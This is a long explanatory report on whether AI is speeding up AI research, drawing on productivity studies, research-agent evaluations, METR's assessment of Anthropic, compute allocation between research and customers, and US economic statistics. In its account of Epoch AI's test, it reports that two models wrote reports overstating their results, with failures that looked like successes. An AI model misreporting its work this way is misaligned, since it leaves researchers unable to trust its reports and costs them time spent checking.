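The slowdown is out of date, since these programmers were using tools from early 2025, but people may still misjudge how much AI speeds them up. The programmers thought a task took 0.8 times as long with AI when it actually took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by almost half. If Anthropic's researchers overestimated theirs by the same proportion, their estimated fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. Their error could be smaller or larger, and they were using a far better model.

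METR had trouble repeating the trial with newer tools. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes developers who kept some work out of the study because they expected AI to speed it up. If the study loses the tasks on which AI helps most, it will underestimate the benefit. Many developers had also begun running several agents at once, which makes it hard to time a task. If a programmer supervises three agents for three hours and each finishes one task, each task takes three hours by the clock but only one hour of the programmer's attention.

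The same problems affect companies' internal surveys. METR criticized Anthropic's staff survey partly for how Anthropic had framed the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it.

### From faster coding to faster research

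Even if each researcher produced four times as much, Anthropic's models wouldn't necessarily improve four times as fast, because experiments can still limit the pace of research.

In a hypothetical project lasting 20 working days, a researcher spends 8 days writing code and 4 on planning and analysis, then waits 8 days for experiments to run. The table shows how much different kinds of AI help would shorten the project.

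| What AI changes | Coding | Planning and analysis | Experiments | Total | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 8 days | 4 days | 8 days | 20 days | 1.0 times |
| Coding is 10 times as fast | 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 12.8 | 1.6 times |
| Coding takes no time | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 1.7 times |
| Coding is 10 times as fast, planning and analysis twice as fast | 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 10.8 | 1.9 times |
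| Coding is 10 times as fast, and experiments need 2.3 times less computing | 0.8 | 4 | 3.5 | 8.3 | 2.4 times |

Tenfold faster coding makes the project only 1.6 times as fast, and no further improvement in coding can make it more than 1.7 times as fast. Better experiments help more because waiting for experiments is now the longest stage.

The company as a whole could gain even less than this. If its chips are already in constant use, faster coding only lengthens the queue of experiments waiting for them. AI would then help only by choosing better experiments or reducing the compute each one needs.

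### Tests of AI as a researcher

The 2.3-fold saving in the last row of the table comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so the test measured judgment more than programming skill. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. The efficiency of AI models on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that pace, the best model in December 2025 would have been less than a third as efficient as the best experts.

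Anthropic's own tests also show large gains on well-defined problems. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

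In a broader project, agents running on Claude studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

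Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) reported a much less favorable result. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models, which had already been exposed to the method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

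In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

METR tried to cover both kinds of work in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes the results. Models continued to improve exponentially on tasks that a computer can check. METR also asked them to design new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the designs useful. The newest models, such as Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Models also did worse than people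 at scoring philosophical arguments.

These tests disagree largely because a model can find out whether its idea worked more quickly on some tasks than on others. An agent optimizing code can measure whether each change makes it run faster, so it can try hundreds of changes and keep the best. Developers can also use such tasks for reinforcement learning, because a computer can score every attempt. Nobody has an automatic score for whether a new evaluation is useful or a research question is worth asking, so the agent has to rely on its own judgment, which has had much less training.

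The tests also set different standards. Opus 5.5 had to do better than individual experts on the same task. The models in Epoch AI's test had to match a method that people know about because it succeeded, and many human teams with a few thousand dollars would presumably have failed too. Kirgis and colleagues used only two questions, and people who have worked on a question themselves may be hard to satisfy. If research skill really doubles every three months, a test from July also understates what the best models could do in October.

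OpenAI's internal results show the same unevenness in everyday work. Udinmwen reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. An agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher hours if its failures are easy to spot. If they look like successes, as they did in Epoch AI's test, checking the work could take up much of the time saved.

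Anthropic has looked for signs that judgment is improving too. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken an unproductive detour. Various models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. Opus 4.5's proposal was rated better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's was rated better 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so these results don't show that Claude had better judgment than they did. But the higher score for the later model is some evidence that judgment can improve along with other abilities.

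### How fast are models getting better?

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time on tasks that take people an hour. Anthropic cites horizons of about four minutes for its best model in March 2024, 90 minutes a year later, and 12 hours a year after that.

These figures show growth slowing from about 22-fold in the first year to 8-fold in the second, but progress may have sped up once task difficulty is taken into account. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found, from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, that a 30-minute task is barely harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling in length. If growth up to 30 minutes is almost entirely discounted, the first year's gain was about threefold and the second year's was eightfold.

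This comparison is only suggestive because the horizons are imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in estimating how long people take to complete tasks could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Agents' time horizons are also much longer on benchmarks than in real research. Naam (2026) found in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, the horizons predicted from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had predicted. This could be partly because researchers give agents harder and messier work as the models improve. Even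 so, doubling benchmark progress may produce considerably less than twice as much useful research.

Pretraining loss doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December with Anthropic's curve. Both curves fall over time. Outsiders can compare how steeply they fall, but can't tell which company's models have the lower loss, because each company measures loss with its own code.

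Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, and Kaplan gave several examples of how much this leaves out. The Japanese site oaoage lists the examples along with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
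| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a far lower loss than either but scored 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had similar losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. If AI were helping developers improve reinforcement learning, the loss curves of their models might not show it. Kaplan adds that a developer can shift a model's measured loss by changing the training mix or the test format.

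### How fast are algorithms improving?

In Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. They first put many benchmarks on one scale, using models tested on several of them to link the easy tests to the hard ones. They then compared models' scores with their training compute to separate the effect of better software from that of more compute.

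MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a far higher estimate, a 16- to 60-fold improvement a year between 2023 and 2025, based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. A reader objected that this result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers probably used a lot of compute to make up for poor algorithms. Suppose the first model to reach some level used 100 units of compute when the best methods of the day needed only 20. If another developer needs 4 units a year later, the improvement looks 25-fold, although the best methods have improved only fivefold. The sixfold estimate is therefore a better guide to progress at leading developers.

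Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates of its training compute have typically been too high. Such errors would lead outsiders to underestimate algorithmic progress. If they think a model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train when it took 5 × 10^25, they credit compute with a fourfold gain that came from better methods.

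Developers were already improving algorithmic efficiency about sixfold a year when people did nearly all the research, so fast progress doesn't by itself show that AI is doing it. A rise in that rate would be evidence of a speed-up. If algorithmic progress became twice as fast, the same capability would need one thirty-sixth of the compute after a year, as it would after two years at the old rate. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with algorithms being important, because researchers need chips to find better ones.

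### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

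METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

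The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. That could be because Anthropic had understated its earlier progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The first explanation, if correct, would be a good reason to prefer a figure well below 2.

METR was very uncertain but guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Todd had considered other explanations for Anthropic's jump in scores earlier in 2026, such as the company catching up after a slow period or using unusually large amounts of training compute for Mythos, which cost about five times as much as earlier models. METR's later work makes the compute explanation unlikely. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the assessors were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

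The spread of reasoning models isn't a convincing explanation either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three of four measures, starting around April 2024. METR's comparison period began a month earlier, so METR's baseline already includes that faster pace.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. This matches 2 to the power of 0.8, or 1.74, which treats 80% as a share of the multiplication. The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the lower end of METR's range, 2.4 at the upper end, and 1.3 for the figure that includes all developers.

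If the 1.7 figure is right, AI is probably doing more than writing code. In the 20-day project, cutting coding time to zero would barely produce that speed-up. Part of each model's improvement also comes from additional training compute rather than research, so research must have sped up by more than 1.7-fold for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. This is why Lifland and colleagues consider 1.7-fold faster progress a much bigger change than staff who are 1.7 times as productive.

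Readers can't check the evidence that Anthropic removed from the assessment, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations. But Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so it probably wasn't looking for one. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, although Anthropic removed the analysis behind that conclusion too.

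Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts substantially in response. In August, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. All the forecasters now expect that in 2027 a company will be able to do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. One method extrapolates the growth in staff members' estimates of their own productivity and gives a date of mid-2028, while another extrapolates Anthropic's automation figures and gives late 2027. These forecasts rely on short trends and partly on the same company's data. They also assume that progress won't soon slow, as it could if r is below 1.

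### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company was less confident about this than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Once models score close to the maximum, a test can't measure further improvement.

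According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the report was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

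The number 2 matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. The policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" is two years of progress at the average 2018–2024 pace within one year. Rijo reports that Anthropic added a warning to its November 2 filing that it "may imminently meet" this definition. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, read METR's report and the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

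Part of the disagreement may come from what people compare the current pace with. Suppose progress before April 2024 ran at 1 unit a year. Epoch AI's 90% acceleration would raise that to 1.9 units, and METR's doubling would raise it again to 3.8. If AI accounts for a factor of 1.7, Anthropic would be making about 2.2 units a year without it. Anthropic's test in August used research without AI as the baseline, and the resulting speed-up of 1.7 falls short of the threshold. Against the pace before April 2024, progress is almost four times as fast, and AI alone adds about 1.6 units a year, more than the one extra unit needed to turn one year's progress into two.

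## How do AI companies divide compute between research and customers?

Suppose a chip earns an AI developer $15,000 a year from customers, after the other costs of serving them. A developer that uses the chip for experiments instead gives up that money, so its managers must expect that year's experiments to be worth at least $15,000. If AI is speeding up Anthropic's research as much as METR estimates, a chip used for research may be worth more to the company than it was a year ago, which would give Anthropic a reason to move chips from serving customers to research.

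They could expect this simply because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from recent models, so it has to keep improving them to keep its customers, whether or not it ever automates research.

### Estimates of the split

The table shows research compute as a share of research and customer compute combined.

| Company and period | Research compute | Compute for customers | Research share | Source of the figures |
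| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | Press reports on investor documents, partly projections |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $9 billion | About $8.7 billion | About half | A projection and an outside estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | Press reports on company projections |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | Stock market listing documents |
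| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | Stock market listing documents |

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports on documents that investors received that September, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. The reports listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts research spending in 2024 at $2 billion. If the period was three years, training and research would together make up 77% of the total. The estimate also leaves out what Microsoft spent to run OpenAI's models in its own products, and including that would lower the research share.

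Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and customers. Epoch AI's other figures are consistent with this. It cites a projection of about $9 billion for research compute and estimates that inference cost $4 billion from August to December, when OpenAI earned $6 billion. If inference costs followed revenue all year, they came to about $8.7 billion. These estimates probably rely on some of the same press reports, so their agreement is only mild confirmation.

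OpenAI's research capacity grew even as research's share of its compute fell. Epoch AI estimates that the company's total computing capacity grew from 386,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. Applying each year's split to those totals implies that research capacity roughly tripled while capacity for customers grew more than eightfold, which is the pattern to expect from ordinary revenue growth.

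Anthropic's 2025 figures are less reliable. Epoch AI counted a reported $4.1 billion in training costs as research compute and estimated the cost of serving customers from a reported gross margin of 40%. It calls the result "somewhat speculative". The two amounts add up to $6.8 billion, close to the total of about $7.3 billion in Anthropic's own quarterly accounts, but that comparison doesn't test the split between research and customers.

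Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives only a total for Anthropic's compute spending in the second quarter of 2026, $5.6 billion. Serving customers cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025. At that rate it would have cost $6.9 billion in the quarter, more than the total. The cost per dollar of revenue must therefore have fallen by about a fifth even if Anthropic did no research, and by about two-thirds if research still took 60% of its compute. Both are possible, so the split between research and customers can't be worked out from the total.

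MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, have the most reliable figures because both had to publish detailed accounts before listing their shares in January 2026. They also devote the largest shares of their compute to research, in Z.ai's case because it had few customers to serve and earned only $27 million in the half-year.

A more detailed split is an illustration and not an estimate of any company's compute use. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, use it to show what a company might disclose:

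| Use | Share in the example |
| --- | --- |
| Research that makes models more capable | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the company also training on the results | 2% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research, such as some safety work | 4% |
| Idle chips | 7% |

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, projects how the split could change. In the scenario, the leading company uses about 35% of its compute for research experiments and 20% for generating training data, but only 5–10% for running the AI researchers. If that is right, someone who tracked only how much a developer's staff and agents use its models would miss most of the shift toward research.

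### What counts as research?

A training run serves both research and customers, because the finished model can help design its successor and answer customers' questions. But final runs are a fairly small part of research compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate their share at about 10% at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. If all of OpenAI's final runs in 2024 counted as customer compute, its research share would drop from 74% to 66%.

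The remaining research compute goes to experiments, synthetic training data and models that the company never releases. Most of it is just as hard to classify by purpose. An experiment that leads to a better coding model could both raise next year's sales and speed up next year's research.

Internal use of models causes a bigger problem. Suppose a developer uses 50 units of compute for customers, 40 for experiments and 10 for its staff's AI agents. Then the agents' compute use triples to 30 units and nothing else changes.

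| How the company classifies its agents | Research share before | Research share after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As inference, together with customers | 40% | 33% |
| As research | 50% | 58% |

The same change counts as a move away from research under one definition and toward it under the other. The second definition is also imperfect, because some of those agents may be doing work other than research, such as fixing the billing system. Reinforcement learning is hard to classify too, because the model produces huge numbers of practice answers during training, and each one is technically inference.

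Customer data also makes it harder to separate research compute from compute used to serve customers. When an AI developer trains on a customer's coding session, the computation that ran the session has both earned revenue and produced research material. Dean and Larsen therefore give such sessions their own category.

Safety work is hard to classify because it often makes models more useful. For example, a method that stops a model from ignoring instructions also makes it a better research assistant. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety, though they admit that the boundary is hard to define. This broad category suits their purpose of letting companies prove that they have slowed down, because a narrower one would make it easier to disguise capability research. It is less useful for distinguishing transformative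 gains from ordinary revenue growth, because it combines work on the next commercial model with work on automating research.

Research's share of compute also depends on whether it is measured by spending or by calculations performed. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, because jobs fail or researchers pause between them, so research's share of spending can overstate its share of calculations. Spending is still the better measure of what a developer gives up to do research, since a chip waiting for the next experiment can't be used to serve customers.

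### How companies could disclose the split

Dean and Larsen propose a procedure with four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips. For a research job, it records the owner, chip type, time, code and data, along with any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For a customer's job, it records the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the session will feed into training. It also keeps the transcript, unless the customer has an agreement that rules this out.
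2. It converts different chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. AI systems and people then classify the jobs, and the company estimates how much compute sat idle.
3. It publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, with its conversion rates, an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as not improving capabilities.
4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

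The links between jobs help the auditor classify internal agents. If an agent launches a training experiment, the log connects the two, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on the transcript alone.

The random sample gives projects that use more compute a higher chance of selection. If a company mislabeled a project that used 10% of its supposedly non-capability compute, 30 draws would include it about 96% of the time. A project that used 1% would appear only 26% of the time. If the company split the large project into ten small ones, at least one piece would still appear 96% of the time, but each piece might look harmless on its own.

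Dean and Larsen think the basic procedure would fail against a company under strong pressure to cheat, but they argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. Two of the weaknesses that worry them most can arise without a deliberate lie: a company may do research on outside computers that the logs don't cover, and its staff may classify borderline work generously. An error of six percentage points would hardly matter if research rose from 50% to 70% of compute, but it could hide a change of a few points or make one appear where there was none.

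They would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that developers publish under California's SB 53, then move it as soon as possible to a channel with stronger penalties, such as financial reports.

Anthropic has also proposed that developers publish their compute split, but it seems less willing to change the split on its own. Mowshowitz reads its October filing to mean that it will accept outside evaluators inside the company, but that other steps to slow AI development have to apply across the industry. If developers agreed to slow down, the split would become harder to interpret. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, capability research falls to 20% of compute and serving customers rises to 51%. An observer who didn't know about the agreement could mistake that shift for a loss of confidence in research.

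### Models that stay inside the company

A developer that expected its best model to transform research might keep the model for its own staff, because selling access would use chips that could otherwise run more AI researchers.

There are also strong ordinary explanations for why a company might not release a model. A new model needs safety testing, and a large one may cost too much to serve. If it uses five times as much compute per answer as a smaller model, the developer has to charge about five times as much per answer to earn what it could have earned by serving more customers with the smaller one. A developer may also withhold a model for commercial reasons because it fears that competitors will distill it, meaning train their own models on its outputs. Many unreleased models are failed or intermediate experiments.

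The length of the delay and the amount of internal use are better evidence than the existence of an unreleased model. A developer that had finished its safety tests and had customers ready to pay the full cost, but still kept the model internal for six months, would be acting as if internal use was worth more than selling access. Dean and Larsen's logs would help an auditor check this because they would record which model each internal inference job used.

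OpenAI evidently increased its research in 2025 while hurrying to get the results to customers. Epoch AI thinks the company probably avoided spending more time and compute on training GPT-5 because of strong market pressure. It also thinks GPT-5 took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though its final training run was smaller.

### Limits on customers

Developers can ration customers' compute through usage limits, waiting lists or slower service. This could free chips for research, but it is also a normal response to a shortage, especially for subscriptions. If a subscriber pays $200 a month and uses $500 of compute, for example, limiting that person's use saves the developer money, and revenue falls only if the subscriber leaves.

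Turning away a customer who pays per use is different, because the developer loses a profitable sale. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage-based charges, so limits on those customers would be more informative. Even then, an observer would need to know that the chips went to research and not to a customer with a larger contract.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic offered discounts and cut prices on new models. A developer that wanted to free up chips for research could raise prices until some customers left. This pricing suggests a response to competition from OpenAI more than a plan to save chips for research, although Anthropic could have been increasing its research compute at the same time.

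### Renting extra chips, or renting them out

Rijo reports that Anthropic paid a premium for short-term compute that quarter. A developer might do this because extra research was worth more than the high rent, or because it had sold more AI use than its long-term contracts could supply. Knowing which jobs ran on the rented chips wouldn't show which reason applied. If a developer has 100 chips under contract and rents 50 more, it can put customers on the rented chips and research on the others, or the reverse, and do the same work either way.

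A developer reveals more by what it does when it needs less compute to serve customers. Parekh reports that Anthropic had returned some chips by late November, though it could have kept them for experiments if it valued additional research above the rent. It may have had cheaper capacity arriving under its long-term contracts, but the return is still some evidence against the idea that it wanted every chip it could get.

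SpaceX develops frontier models but also rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, its direct competitors, according to Epoch AI. Forlini values SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic at up to $120.5 billion through 2029. SpaceX's managers apparently expect to gain more from renting out those chips than from using them for their own models. They may need the money, or they may think Anthropic can do more with the chips than they can.

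Google also supplies compute to Anthropic, which competes with Google DeepMind. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns in its filing that its cloud suppliers could put their own computing needs first. If those suppliers began refusing profitable rentals to give their own researchers more chips, that would be stronger evidence of a capability return than anything in their current contracts, whereas taking the chips back to serve their own customers would only show that their products were selling well.

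## Do economic statistics and asset prices show a transformation?

If automated research were transforming the economy, the effects would eventually spread beyond AI companies and appear in national statistics. Bond and share prices might change years earlier if investors expected this. US statistics through the third quarter of 2026 show strong growth, but similar growth has happened many times before, and market prices provide only weak evidence of anything more.

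### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed tests for whether growth was about to accelerate without limit. He defined a singularity as the point where the economy grows more than 20% a year.

The tests come from a model with two inputs, labor and "information capital" such as computers and software. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. If it is above 1, companies can keep replacing workers with computers as computers get cheaper. Capital's share of income then rises, and growth accelerates because capital can produce more capital. If it is below 1, labor becomes the bottleneck and better computers eventually stop raising growth. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and computers that improve 10% a year, growth explodes after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of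 income passes 80%.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates three of the tests and adds others. The table compares its July 2026 readings with Nordhaus's results, which are based on data up to about 2015.

| Test | What a singularity would require | Nordhaus's result | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labor | Above 1, so that labor doesn't hold back growth | Unclear, close to 1 | Dropped, because timely estimates don't exist |
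| Productivity growth | Rises as computers take over work | Negative | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income | Approaches 100% | Weakly positive | Still rising |
| Capital compared with output | Rises faster and faster | Negative | Dropped, because it could move either way |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Approaches 100% | Weakly positive | Rising |
| Productivity gains that official data miss | Appear in industries that use computers | Negative | Dropped, because regular data don't exist |

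Nordhaus also tested whether consumers were shifting their spending toward products that were rapidly getting cheaper. If they were, the fastest-improving industries would make up a growing share of the economy and raise overall growth. The data showed a slight shift the other way, enough to slow growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

In July, Stanford's tracker classed six of its twelve indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence of transformation and two as strong evidence, and concluded that none of this was decisive. The two strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research, had both been rising for decades before modern AI. They count as strong because the tracker compares current values with a trend that it holds flat after 2010, so a long-running rise will eventually look unusual even if it does not accelerate.

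One of the neutral indicators is closer to what a transformation through AI would need. The tracker estimates the share of electronics spending that goes to owners of capital, counting every supplier along the chain. A share of 100% would mean that machines were making machines with no human labor. The share is flat or slightly falling.

Extrapolating the tests gives dates that vary widely with the period used. Nordhaus projected that capital's share of income would rise 0.47 percentage points a year and reach 80% around 2100. By the third quarter of 2026 the share had reached about 47%. At Nordhaus's rate it would reach 80% in 2096, so a decade of new data has hardly changed the forecast. But the share rose one percentage point between the first and third quarters of 2026, and at that rate it would reach 80% in the early 2040s.

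One commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that Nordhaus relied on a short run of data and a very particular model of technological change. The objection is fair, especially for the dates. An acceleration is a break from the trend, so a slow trend can't rule one out. The tests are better at detecting a transformation that has begun than at predicting one.

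### The third quarter of 2026

US gross domestic product (GDP), the country's total output, grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The productivity and labor-share figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), except the labor share for 2000, which comes from Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026).

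| Measure | Third quarter of 2026 | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDP growth, annual rate | 4.3% | 2.2% in the second quarter |
| Growth in consumer spending and private fixed investment, annual rate | 5.8% | First estimated at 4.9% |
| Productivity growth during the quarter, annual rate | 4.9% | Highest since the third quarter of 2020 |
| Productivity growth over the past year | 2.4% | 2.2% a year on average since 1947 |
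| Labor's share of business output | 52.7% | 63.9% in early 2000 |

GDP growth in a single quarter is a poor guide to whether the economy is transforming. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that GDP grew at a rate of only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025. *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026) cites real-time estimates that growth was slowing to about 2.9% in the fourth quarter of 2026.

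The yearly productivity figure is much less dramatic than the quarterly one. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown 2.3% a year, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the long-run average. Transformative growth would be several times faster.

Productivity rose 5.0% over the year at nonfinancial corporations but only 2.4% across all nonfarm business. Growth of 5.0% would be strong evidence of transformation if the whole economy kept it up for several years. But nonfinancial corporations produce roughly two-thirds of nonfarm business output, so for both figures to be right, productivity in the remaining third would have to have fallen by almost 3%, which seems unlikely. The figures probably differ in large part because statisticians measure the output of corporations from their reported incomes.

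Optimists have already relied once on early data that turned out to be wrong. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated 2025 productivity growth at about 2.7% and thought the economy was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase". At the time, output seemed to have grown at an annual rate of 3.7% in the last quarter of 2025. The later figure was 0.2%, which means output at the end of the year was nearly 1% lower than it had appeared, so his productivity estimate was probably too high. Later figures can also be higher, as when the bureau raised its estimate of productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 from 3.6% to 4.9%.

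*America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also casts doubt on the optimistic reading. It attributes the recent productivity gains mainly to falling hours, as in 2009, whereas in the 1990s output grew quickly while people worked more hours. The latest data fit this description less well, because hours rose 0.2% over the year, but output growth of only 2.6% is still not a boom.

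### Is AI reducing labor's share of income?

Labor's share is at its lowest since the series began in 1947. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports a record low in a different measure, which goes back to 1929.

Most of the decline happened before AI could have caused it. The share fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 53.7% in early 2026. PIMCO attributes a 5-point fall between 2000 and 2010 to companies moving production abroad.

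Tariffs distort the most recent figures for labor's share of output. Suppose businesses sell $100 of goods and pay workers $54, then raise their prices to $102 to cover $2 of new customs duties. Labor's share falls from 54% to 52.9%, although workers and owners each receive the same amount as before. Haver Analytics removes such taxes from its calculation because neither workers nor owners receive them. With that correction, it found no sign through the first quarter of 2026 that AI had pushed labor's share down.

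Ordinary AI revenue could also reduce labor's share of national income. PIMCO calculated in 2025 that the share would fall by about 4 percentage points if businesses paid the AI industry $1.2 trillion a year entirely out of savings on wages. A decline of that size would therefore be consistent with successful AI products and normal economic growth. A fall of 20 percentage points alongside rapid growth would be much harder to explain as the result of ordinary AI revenue.

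### Data centers add to growth before AI does

GDP counts a new data center when a company builds it, whether or not anyone ever uses the AI that runs there. Fast growth during a construction boom is therefore expected under all three outcomes, including a shortfall.

Business investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, according to the first official estimate (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Software investment grew 9.6%, and business investment as a whole grew 12.7%.

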